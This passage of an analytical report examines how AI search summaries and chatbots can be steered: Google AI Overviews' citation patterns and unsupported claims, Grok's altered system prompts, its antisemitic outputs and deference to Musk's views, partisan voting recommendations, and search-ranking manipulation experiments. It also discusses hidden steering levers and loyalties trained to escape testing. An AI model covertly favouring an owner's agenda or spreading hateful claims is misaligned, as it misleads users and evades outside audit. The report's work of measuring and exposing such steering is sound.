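Grossman and colleagues found that pages from Google's own sites, YouTube and google.com, were cited in overviews significantly more often than they appeared among the ordinary links. In Xu and colleagues' data, YouTube was the most-cited site, with 5.5% of citations. Google could offer the same defence as Baidu, that its own site holds a great deal of useful material. Its results pages also often show videos in separate boxes, which a count of organic links may miss. Before extending the EU's self-preferencing decision to overviews, a regulator would need to know whether Google's selection software gives extra weight to Google's own sites, which citation counts cannot show.

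### Why a high Gini coefficient can mislead

Other AI companies face the same question about source concentration. The audit *Synthetic Sources?* put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search services and calculated a Gini coefficient for each. To calculate it, list the cited sites from least to most cited, and let *x*ᵢ be the number of citations that site *i* received and *n* the number of sites. Then

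$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}$$

| Service | Gini coefficient | Different sites cited | Sources per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.648 | 3,964 | 14.7 |
| Gemini | 0.595 | 2,369 | 7.3 |
| Perplexity | 0.563 | 1,750 | 7.9 |
| Copilot | 0.492 | 3,286 | 8.4 |

ChatGPT has the highest coefficient even though it cited the most sites. This is possible because the coefficient measures inequality only among the sites that a service cites. Suppose a service cites only five large newspapers, six times each. Its coefficient is 0, which means perfect equality. If it then also cites five obscure sites once each, the coefficient rises to 0.36, even though readers now see twice as many sites.

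Across the four services, the top 25 sites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59% of cited sites received just one. Government websites received a third of the top 25's citations, and news organisations hardly appeared in that group. The audit did not test the same questions on an ordinary search engine, so its figures cannot show whether chatbots concentrate attention more than links do.

### Political questions and unsupported claims

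Google also decides which subjects get a written answer. It says it holds back overviews on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics", but it does not publish a list. In Xu and colleagues' data, overviews appeared on 7.5% of trending queries about politics, about half the average for all subjects. But when Grossman and colleagues asked what members of Congress and their defeated rivals were known for, 93.8% of the questions produced an overview. The wording of the queries probably explains much of this gap, since a politician's name alone may bring up only links, while a full question about the same person nearly always gets an answer.

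Google's caution also doesn't extend to the wording of the overviews. On debate questions, a third of them opened with a yes or a no, six times the rate for Gemini. The two products use related models, so the difference must come from how Google set them up.

Readers who rarely click the links in an overview rarely check its claims against the sources. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews in their sample into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each with the cited pages. In that comparison, 4.1% of the claims conflicted with a cited page or rested on pages that contradicted each other, and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. Some of the unsupported claims may have come from social media posts, which the researchers did not collect. Claims that cited well-regarded sources were no more reliable, so Google could not fix the problem just by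 citing better-regarded websites.

### The change on Covid

Google's treatment of Covid queries is the clearest sign that it made an editorial decision. In autumn 2024, Aral and colleagues found overviews on 1% of their Covid queries. In 2025, the same queries produced overviews 66% of the time. Overviews had already appeared on 51% of health queries in 2024, so Google was evidently treating Covid as a special case that year and had stopped by 2025. The sample contained only 74 Covid queries, but a change this large is very unlikely to be due to the choice of queries.

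Aral and colleagues link the change to American politics. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order condemning federal efforts against online misinformation, and they write that exposure to AI answers on Covid then jumped "almost overnight". Their data cannot show this timing, because they have only one measurement from before the order and one from at least seven months after it. Google could have made the change at any time between the two, and for other reasons. By 2025 Covid was no longer a rapidly evolving subject, Google's models had improved, and the company was showing more overviews on every subject. Political pressure may also have played a part, but no document or statement from Google supports that explanation.

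The working test for manipulation does not help much here because Google's stated criteria are so broad that either policy would satisfy them. Both withholding the answers in 2024 and providing them in 2025 may have been sensible, but the public learned of the change only because researchers happened to have saved the earlier results. The new answers were also harder to check, since only half of the Covid overviews showed any sources, compared with 92% of overviews on other subjects.

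### The publishers' dilemma

Until mid-2026, a publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of AI Overviews had to use settings that also affected how they appeared in ordinary search results. It could tell Google not to index a page, which removed the page from search, or not to show a preview, which left a bare link that fewer people were likely to click.

Google offered a separate setting, called Google-Extended, for sites that did not want Gemini to train on their pages or use them as sources. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including The New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, that Gemini never cited, and all of them had blocked it with this setting. The setting does not apply to AI Overviews, yet Overviews were also less likely to cite sites that used it, for reasons nobody outside Google knows. Publishers that meant only to opt out of Gemini may therefore have lost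 visibility in AI Overviews as well.

A proper opt-out removes the penalty in the ordinary results, but it may not bring readers back. On the experiment's figures, the top organic link gets about 12 clicks per 100 searches when an overview appears, compared with 23 if there were no overview. If the site with that link opts out alone, Google can write much the same overview from other sites' pages. The link then still gets about 12 clicks, and the site loses any clicks that came from its citation in the overview.

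Agarwal and Sen found that citations in overviews brought only about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an overview, citations bring about three clicks per 100 searches, divided among perhaps eight sources. Staying in overviews therefore gains a site very little, and leaving on its own gains it even less. A site would get its other 11 clicks back only if so many publishers opted out at the same time that Google could no longer write a decent answer, so each publisher has a reason to wait for the rest.

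A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position, at least until other sites repeat it, but most articles have close substitutes. Agarwal and Sen add that appearing in overviews might eventually help a site's ordinary ranking, in which case a site that opted out would lose that benefit. They also doubt that licensing payments would solve the problem. Payments could replace some advertising revenue, but not the subscribers and regular readers that visits bring, and large publishers would negotiate better terms than small ones.

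Google has less to lose from overviews than the websites they cite. In the experiment, overviews did not measurably reduce clicks on Google's advertisements. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages cited in overviews carried display advertising, which earns money only when people visit, while Google's own advertisements continued to appear on the same results pages as the overviews.

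### What regulators have ordered

Britain acted first. In June 2026 its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, ordered Google to let publishers withdraw from its AI search features without losing their ranking. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, sets out the terms. The opt-out covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover, Google's personalised mobile feed. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and let them stop it from using their content to fine-tune its models. It has nine months to comply and must then report regularly on whether it is doing so.

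Google said it was already testing the opt-out with a small number of British sites and would extend it worldwide, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026). It also promised a dashboard showing publishers which of their pages appear in AI results. The CMA suggested that the opt-out would strengthen publishers in negotiations over payment, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). It will do so only if publishers can credibly threaten to use it, and most publishers would do Google almost no harm by opting out on their own.

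The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's AI search features in December 2025, which could lead to fines of up to 10% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. In July 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire about the new opt-out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the Commission asked whether they planned to use it and what would persuade them to. It also asked about Google's decision in May to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single AI search feature. Since the merger, a publisher that opts out disappears from a larger part of Google.

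Turkey's competition authority went further than Britain's by entitling news sites to non-discriminatory terms based on the value of their content. Its interim order of 8 October 2026 also lets them leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in search (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). An entitlement to payment would help publishers that stay in the AI features, which an opt-out can't do.

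France was one of the last large markets without AI Overviews until Google launched them there, along with AI Mode, on 22 July 2026. Within weeks, a press trade association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for using articles in these features, as Stanciuc reported in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026). On 29 October, five organisations representing magazines, specialist publications, online news sites and digital marketing businesses announced a complaint to the European Commission. They said publishers depend on Google for their audience while Google uses their work to build a substitute for their sites, without giving them effective control over it.

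The French publishers' public statement contains no traffic figures, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Such figures should be easier to produce in France than elsewhere because AI Overviews arrived there late. French Wikipedia served as a comparison group in 2024 because its readers mostly had no overviews. Researchers can now compare its search traffic before and after July 2026 with that of the German edition, whose readers had by then had overviews for more than a year.

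## Grok and the steering of AI answers by owners and governments

Studies of AI Overviews can measure what Google shows people, but they seldom uncover any instruction that produced it. Several of Grok's instructions, however, have become public. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk founded, and it also replies to posts on his social network, X. Musk has promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI and has complained publicly when Grok's answers sounded too left-wing.

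### Two unauthorised changes

In February 2025, X users found a new line in Grok's system prompt that instructed the chatbot to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The line was easy to confirm because Grok would repeat its prompt to anyone who asked. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users complained. It cannot have affected Grok 3 for much more than a week, because xAI had only just released that model.

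The instruction worked like a delisting that applied to one claim about two people. It meets the working test for manipulation because it departed from xAI's stated aim of truth-seeking and xAI had not announced it. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should because users could read the prompt. This is a fair point about detection, but the incident also showed that one employee could change Grok's answers about the company's owner without anyone else's approval.

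The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For several hours, Grok answered posts on unrelated subjects by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless claim that Musk had helped to spread. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Neowin reported that the person had got around xAI's review process and that the company did not name them. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

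xAI had now blamed an employee acting alone twice in three months. Either its controls were very weak or the explanation was incomplete, and nothing public settles which.

### July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. It instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*) and to assume that viewpoints in the media were biased. Late on 7 July, a separate update to xAI's code brought some old instructions back into use. Grok then praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to a letter to Musk published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*), Grok used one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

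The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", while the company blamed the old instructions and said it had removed them, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it collects from the web probably contributed. These explanations are compatible. The company had apparently tried to make Grok blunter, and there is no evidence that anyone there wanted this outcome.

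xAI released a new model, Grok 4, that same week, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt. As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes, the model's visible log included a search of X for Musk's posts on the conflict, followed by the one-word answer "Israel".

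Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok did not look up Musk and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". Willison guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and so searched for his views when asked for its own. On 15 July, less than a week after the first reports, xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction for Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

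If that explanation is right, nobody ordered Grok to defer to Musk, so the behaviour does not count as manipulation under the working test, even though it gave the owner's opinions extra weight. Users noticed it only because xAI displayed Grok's searches, since the answer "Israel" would otherwise have looked like any other.

### How far a prompt can move a model

xAI's decision to publish its prompts made an unusually good test possible. The New York Times put 41 political questions from the polling organisation NORC to Grok through its developer interface, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. Replaying old prompts in this way shows what the instructions do, separately from what the model learned in training.

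By 11 July 2025, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). Some changes followed complaints by Musk. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his (WUSF, 2025).

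An owner can therefore replace a single answer overnight, but changing a model's general outlook is harder. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, and he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans who rated chatbots' answers to contentious questions judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Despite Musk's public complaints about "woke" AI, Grok evidently did not sound conservative to the public.

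### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, as a rival to Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections but, unlike on Wikipedia, cannot edit the articles. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared the two and found that much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia's text. Articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more than others. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to sites such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

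Grokipedia, Musk's online encyclopedia, can extend his influence beyond Grok because other companies' chatbots retrieve pages from the web. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia nine times in a test of just over a dozen questions. The test was too small to show how often this happens, but ChatGPT users who receive such answers have not chosen Musk's product, and only those who check the citations would know that they are reading its claims.

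### The 2026 election test

According to Fox News, Musk and X promoted Grok 4.20, a test version released in early 2026, as the least "politically correct" chatbot. That October, the research studio Convovo tested a later version, Grok 4.7, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It asked both models, which could search the web, whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, published by the Taiwanese site yam News (2026), gives the counts.

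| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Another candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Grok chose the Republican in 92% of the answers that picked a major party, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. Counting refusals, the shares are 66% and 75%. The local electorate had little effect on GPT's picks. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026)).

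Grok also searched more often for immigration, taxes, energy and crime, and GPT for health and abortion. A conservative Christian voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and the social network X in 41%, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). In a 30-race test without web search, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused to choose in 27 of the races and chose a Democrat in the other three.

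Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, concluded that GPT's preference was already in its weights, while Grok's came mainly from its search terms and sources. His conclusion about GPT is well supported, but the one about Grok is less certain, because a model's refusals to answer without search provide little evidence of its trained preferences, and training also shapes which searches it runs. Grok's three Democratic picks are consistent with a left-leaning model whose searches pushed its answers to the right, but three answers are a very small sample.

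Convovo did not show that Musk had ordered any of this. In November 2025, conservative users posted screenshots of Grok recommending a straight Democratic ticket in Virginia, which PJ Media (2025) reported with some alarm. Grok's answers probably changed over the following year, though a handful of screenshots is hard to compare with a formal test. Grok also does not always depend on conservative sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on The New York Times.

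OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and Convovo confirmed that the consumer apps of both companies refused to answer the question. Parikh then got similar recommendations from the apps with simple prompts, though few voters will go to that trouble. The same preferences could matter more when someone asks which issues to consider in an election, since a chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse that question.

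### Four ways to steer a model

Owners can change what a model learns, what it is rewarded for, what they tell it and what it reads.

| Lever | Cost | Precision | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high, since it usually means training a new model | Low | Almost nothing directly |
| Later training on preferred answers | Moderate | Fairly high, with side effects on other subjects | Changes between versions, if someone tests both |
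| System prompt | Close to zero | High for one answer, low for a general outlook | The text, if the company publishes it or the model repeats it |
| Filters on retrieval | Low | High for a named site or claim | The sources cited, but not those left out |

Musk's response to the July failures was to be more selective about the training data for the next model. This approach is slow and expensive, and nobody can predict exactly how removing a million web pages, for example, will change a model's answer to a question about taxes.

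After a model's initial training, people or other models compare its possible answers, and the developer adjusts it to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This costs much less than training a new model from scratch. Perplexity used further training to make DeepSeek's model discuss subjects censored in China. An owner could use the same method to make a model gentler towards a politician, and there would be no written instruction for users to find.

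The sources an AI model retrieves can change its answers even when the model itself stays the same. Before Japan's election in February 2026, five AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the result to which sources the models could access. This could happen without anyone intending it, but an owner could also produce it deliberately by blocking a few newspapers, and each answer would still match its sources.

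Crude instructions give themselves away. Anyone could see that "white genocide" did not belong in a reply about something else, so a single screenshot was good evidence. A trained-in leaning appears only as a pattern across many answers. Suppose a neutral model would favour each side half the time, and the model under test favours one side with probability *p*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly this many independent answers:

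$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The tester needs about 194 answers if *p* is 0.6 and about 782 if it is 0.55. A tester can collect that many, but people who use the chatbot for their own questions never will. Even a large sample could miss a loyalty trained to appear only in rare circumstances.

Testers also have to decide what counts as neutral, and an even split is often the wrong standard because the evidence may favour one side. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking the public to judge. Stanford GSB describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. These ratings measure how answers sound to people, which is what matters for trust, but an accurate answer can sound partisan.

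### Pressure from Washington and the states

Governments can influence AI answers by pressuring the companies that control them. China does so through licensing. President Trump used federal purchasing instead, and on 23 July 2025 he signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, without handing over the model's weights.

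Read literally, this is close to the working test for manipulation, and much of it is sensible. A government department has good reason to avoid a chatbot with a hidden agenda. But the order's main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration was campaigning against, and the officials who judge the models' neutrality work for a president whom the models have to describe. The order formally covers only federal purchases, but it could easily affect other customers too, because a company that sells one model to everybody has little reason to maintain a separate version for the government.

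State officials have applied pressure more directly. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly placed Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated the rankings as possible consumer deception and demanded internal records on how the companies built their systems. Microsoft's Copilot had declined to produce a ranking. Such rankings are opinions, and investigating companies over unflattering opinions of a president gives them a reason to make their chatbots refuse these questions.

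Companies have responded mainly by publishing their own measurements of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of it. A month later Anthropic published a test of even-handedness on which its Claude models scored about 95%. The order was probably one of several motives, since Meta had announced in April 2025, before the order, that it wanted to reduce its models' leftward lean.

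Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so OpenAI's figure is less reassuring than it sounds. When The Washington Post asked the model behind ChatGPT political questions in 2026, nearly every answer contained only left-leaning arguments, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Grok also leaned left in that test. About a year of federal pressure had therefore not made the leading models conservative, at least on the Post's questions. The pressure may have changed which questions they decline, which a test of their answers would not show.

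### What published prompts and specifications leave out

Besides system prompts, some companies publish a model specification, a longer document that describes how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, says that the assistant should not pursue an agenda of its own. Outsiders can use a specification as the stated criteria for the working test and check published prompts for departures from it.

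AI companies differ in whether they publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products, and found that Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading models. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. One from 2026, which Willison reproduces, covers Anthropic's suspension of two Claude models that June to comply with American export controls. It gives the dates and tells Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly". Publishing these prompts is useful because a company could also use them to have its model give a self-serving account of a dispute with the government.

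Publishing a chatbot's prompts helps only if the published text is complete. After the July failures, xAI blamed an instruction that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find those words in the prompt history that xAI had published since May. The company was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each one automatically when it goes into use. That would prevent forgotten updates, but outsiders would still have to trust that no other part of the system adds instructions.

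Even a complete prompt would not have explained why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, or why GPT chose Democrats when it had no sources to read, because those tendencies came from training. A specification describes the behaviour that training is supposed to produce, but outsiders cannot tell from it which answers the raters rewarded or whether the model learned that behaviour. Neither prompts nor specifications normally list the websites that a retrieval system blocks or ranks lower.

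Convovo ran into this limit in October 2026. Its request to Grok's developer interface carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The researchers could establish only the length of this hidden text, and could not read or remove it. The text may be harmless. xAI has published text of this kind before, and the Future of Life Institute's list includes the prompts that xAI adds to developers' requests.

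## Experiments on biased rankings and biased AI summaries

An owner who biases a ranking or a chatbot gains political influence only if the bias changes what people think. Researchers can test this by building a mock search engine or chatbot, randomly assigning people to different versions, and comparing their opinions afterwards. Testing the effect in a real election is much harder, where voters already have opinions and hear from many other sources.

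### The 2015 experiments

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson ran the best-known experiments. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015) reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. SEME is the shift in opinion that researchers measure when people use search results biased towards one side. Epstein reprinted the paper in full in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, and drew much larger conclusions from it.

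Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real search results on five pages. In the American experiments, one group saw the web pages most favourable to the first candidate at the top and those most favourable to the second at the bottom. Another group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Everyone could open all 30 web pages. Afterwards they again rated the candidates and said whom they would vote for.

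The first four experiments used the 2010 Australian election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because Americans knew almost nothing about either candidate. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 national election, with people who had not yet voted. Its rankings favoured one of the three main candidates, and it had no control group.

| Experiment | Participants | How the researchers hid the bias | Rise in support for the favoured candidate | Noticed the bias |
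|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 102 | Not at all | 48.4% | 25% |
| San Diego, second | 102 | One opposing result in fourth place | 63.3% | 15% |
| San Diego, third | 102 | One opposing result in third place | 36.7% | 0% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | One opposing result in third place | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| India, online | 2,150 | Not specified | 10.6% | 0.5% |

A single opposing result near the top seems to have hidden the bias from most people, but the test for whether they noticed it was strict. Epstein and Robertson asked whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants, and counted only those whose written comments used words such as "biased" or "slanted". Asking directly about bias would have prompted people to say yes. They accept that they probably missed some people who noticed, and someone could easily notice a one-sided page without being bothered by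 it.

In the American online experiment, support rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and by 36.3% among the rest. This comparison can't support Epstein's conclusion that awareness does not protect people, because the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice. People who read more of the one-sided pages were probably more likely both to notice the bias and to be persuaded. With only 120 people in the group that noticed, the difference may also be due to chance.

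### What a 37% rise means

Epstein and Robertson call their measure "vote manipulation power" (VMP). It is the proportional rise in the number of people who support the candidate favoured by their ranking:

$$VMP = \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

Here *x* is the number of people who supported the favoured candidate before the search and *x′* is the number afterwards, both totalled across the groups that saw biased rankings. In the American online experiment, each group had 700 people. Gillard's supporters rose from 317 to 489 in the group whose ranking favoured her, and Abbott's rose from 384 to 472 in the group whose ranking favoured him.

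$$VMP = \frac{(489 + 472) - (317 + 384)}{317 + 384} = \frac{260}{701} = 37.1\%$$

But the two groups contained 1,400 people, so a net gain of 260 supporters changed vote share by only 18.6 percentage points. When half the voters already support the favoured candidate, the VMP is twice the change in vote share, and this multiple grows as initial support falls. A candidate who goes from 10 to 14 supporters among 100 voters has gained four points but has a VMP of 40%. In India, support rose from 728 to 805 among 2,150 people, which is a VMP of 10.6% and a gain of 3.6 points.

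The combined figure can also hide a lopsided result. In the first San Diego experiment, Gillard gained 14 supporters from the ranking that favoured her, while Abbott gained one from his. Zweig makes this point in *Watching the watchers*, a critique published by the research group AlgorithmWatch, and adds that the measure can exceed 100% in a three-way race. Zweig thinks the clearest reading of the Indian experiment is that biased rankings shifted 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate.

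News reports usually quote two other numbers, 20% and 80%. Zweig traces the 20% to India, where Epstein and Robertson removed from the analysis 56 people who had supported the candidate favoured by the rankings before the search but not afterwards. This raised the VMP from 10.6% to 19.8%. They argued that a real search company would know not to show biased results to people who react against them. But some people change their answers in any survey for no particular reason, and removing only those who switched in the opposite direction to the one intended will make almost any treatment look stronger.

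The 80% figure is the vote manipulation power (VMP) for moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. The researchers calculated VMP for many overlapping groups, and with enough small groups, some will have extreme results by chance. At the low end, support among conservative women in India fell by 11.8%.

*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, published by Epstein's group in 2025, summarises the 2015 paper as showing that biased results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". This confuses the percentage rise in a candidate's supporters with a share of voters. In the American online experiment, the number of supporters rose by 37% (the VMP), but the net shift was under 19% of participants.

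### Which elections a ranking could decide

Epstein and Robertson also offer a formula for the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race:

$$W = i \times u \times VMP$$

Here *i* is the proportion of voters with internet access and *u* is the proportion of those voters who are undecided. The derivation assumes that half of the undecided voters already lean towards the favoured candidate. In an electorate of *T* people, the ranking adds *T* × *i* × *u* × ½ × *VMP* votes. Each of these votes comes from the rival, so the margin changes by twice that number, which cancels the ½. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the VMP is 25%, the search engine could overturn a margin of two percentage points.

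Zweig objects that the VMP adds the effects of two opposite manipulations, while a real manipulator would favour only one candidate. This damages the formula less than it seems to, because the VMP also adds the two groups' initial supporters, so the result is an average. This reasoning holds for two candidates if the undecided voters split evenly and the ranking works about equally well for both.

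The formula's other assumptions are harder to defend. It assumes that every undecided voter with internet access looks up the candidates and sees the biased results. It also needs a VMP that applies to a real campaign, and people who know the candidates are harder to sway. In the American online experiment, the VMP was 38.7% for people who said they knew little about the candidates and 19.3% for those who said they knew more. Replacing the 25% VMP with the Indian figure of 10.6% lowers the margin at risk from 2 points to about 0.8.

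The formula also assumes that changed opinions last until polling day. Epstein and Robertson measured them within minutes and say they cannot rule out that the effect was temporary. They expect that repeated exposure during a campaign would strengthen the effect. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, reports larger shifts after several exposures to similarly biased content. But in a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side repeatedly.

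If half of the undecided voters look up the candidates and a quarter of the shift lasts until they vote, the margin at risk falls from 0.8 points to 0.1. Both fractions are guesses and could be too high or too low. Even a small effect can occasionally matter in a close election, such as Australia's in 2010, where Epstein and Robertson put the margin at 0.24%.

### Warning labels and other topics

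Epstein, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson repeated the experiment with 3,600 people from 39 countries in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017). Without a warning, support for the candidate the ranking favoured rose by 39.0%, close to the earlier American result. A simple alert that the ranking was biased reduced the rise to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the effect.

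This is better evidence about awareness than the earlier comparison, because the researchers chose who received a warning. People who saw the warnings also gave more of their clicks and time to lower-ranked results, so they read a more balanced set of pages. Such warnings would be difficult to introduce, because someone has to decide which rankings deserve one, and a search company that had deliberately biased its results would be unlikely to add one.

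The effect also appears outside elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested three other topics with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about them. This time they did not hide the bias. The last column of the table converts the paper's percentages into points, using the sizes of the groups that saw biased results.

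| Subject | Rise in people choosing the favoured view | Noticed the bias | Change in share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous | 25.0% | 38.2% | 12.6 points |
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 30.9% | 50.3% | 14.7 points |
| Whether people are born gay or choose to be | 17.8% | 28.6% | 9.5 points |

The smallest change was on sexual orientation, the subject participants knew best. This fits the pattern for familiar candidates, although three subjects are too few to establish a rule. Epstein and Li collected the data in March 2016, long before publication, when few people had used anything like a modern chatbot, so the result on artificial intelligence in particular may not hold today.

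### Whether people follow the order or the majority

Biased rankings could change opinions in two ways. People might give more weight to a page because it ranks higher, which psychologists call an order effect. Or they might adopt the view that most of the pages they read support, which is an exposure effect. Epstein and Robertson's design can't separate the two. Their participants spent most of their time on the first page of results, where at least five of the six links supported the same candidate in the two-candidate experiments.

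Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate them by balancing the results. Each of their 364 participants saw ten results, five in favour and five against, on a question about which they had only mild views, such as whether zoos should exist. In the most biased version, all five results on one side came first, while in the least biased version the two sides were mixed. Participants had to spend at least two minutes with the results.

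About 70% of people changed their position by at least one step on a seven-point scale, but the order did not significantly affect how far they moved. In a separate statistical test, the data were about 8.6 times more likely if order had no effect than if it had one.

The choice of measure weakens this result. The main test measured how far each person's opinion moved, but not in which direction. Suppose a ranking in favour of zoos moves everyone one step towards them and a ranking against zoos moves everyone one step away. The average change is then one step in both groups, the same as in a third group whose members each moved one step in a random direction. The test would find no difference between the groups, even though the rankings had determined which way people moved. Draws and colleagues had planned to use direction as well, but dropped it because the rankings favoured opposite sides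 and the changes could have cancelled out. They could have avoided both problems by measuring movement towards the side that each ranking favoured.

In a later, exploratory analysis of the most biased version, people whose ranking put the supporting pages first moved 0.50 steps towards support on average, while people with the opposite ranking moved 0.17 steps away from it. Supporting pages made up 74% of the results the first group clicked and 32% of those the second group clicked. Across the whole experiment, people who read a larger share of supporting pages also became more supportive.

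Order made no difference among the 77 people who read equal numbers of pages from each side, who are the best test of a pure order effect. A modest effect may have gone unnoticed in a group that small. Still, order most plausibly influences opinion mainly by affecting what people read. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) supports this reading, since the bias of a ranking in its experiment helped to predict changes of opinion only among people who clicked through to an article.

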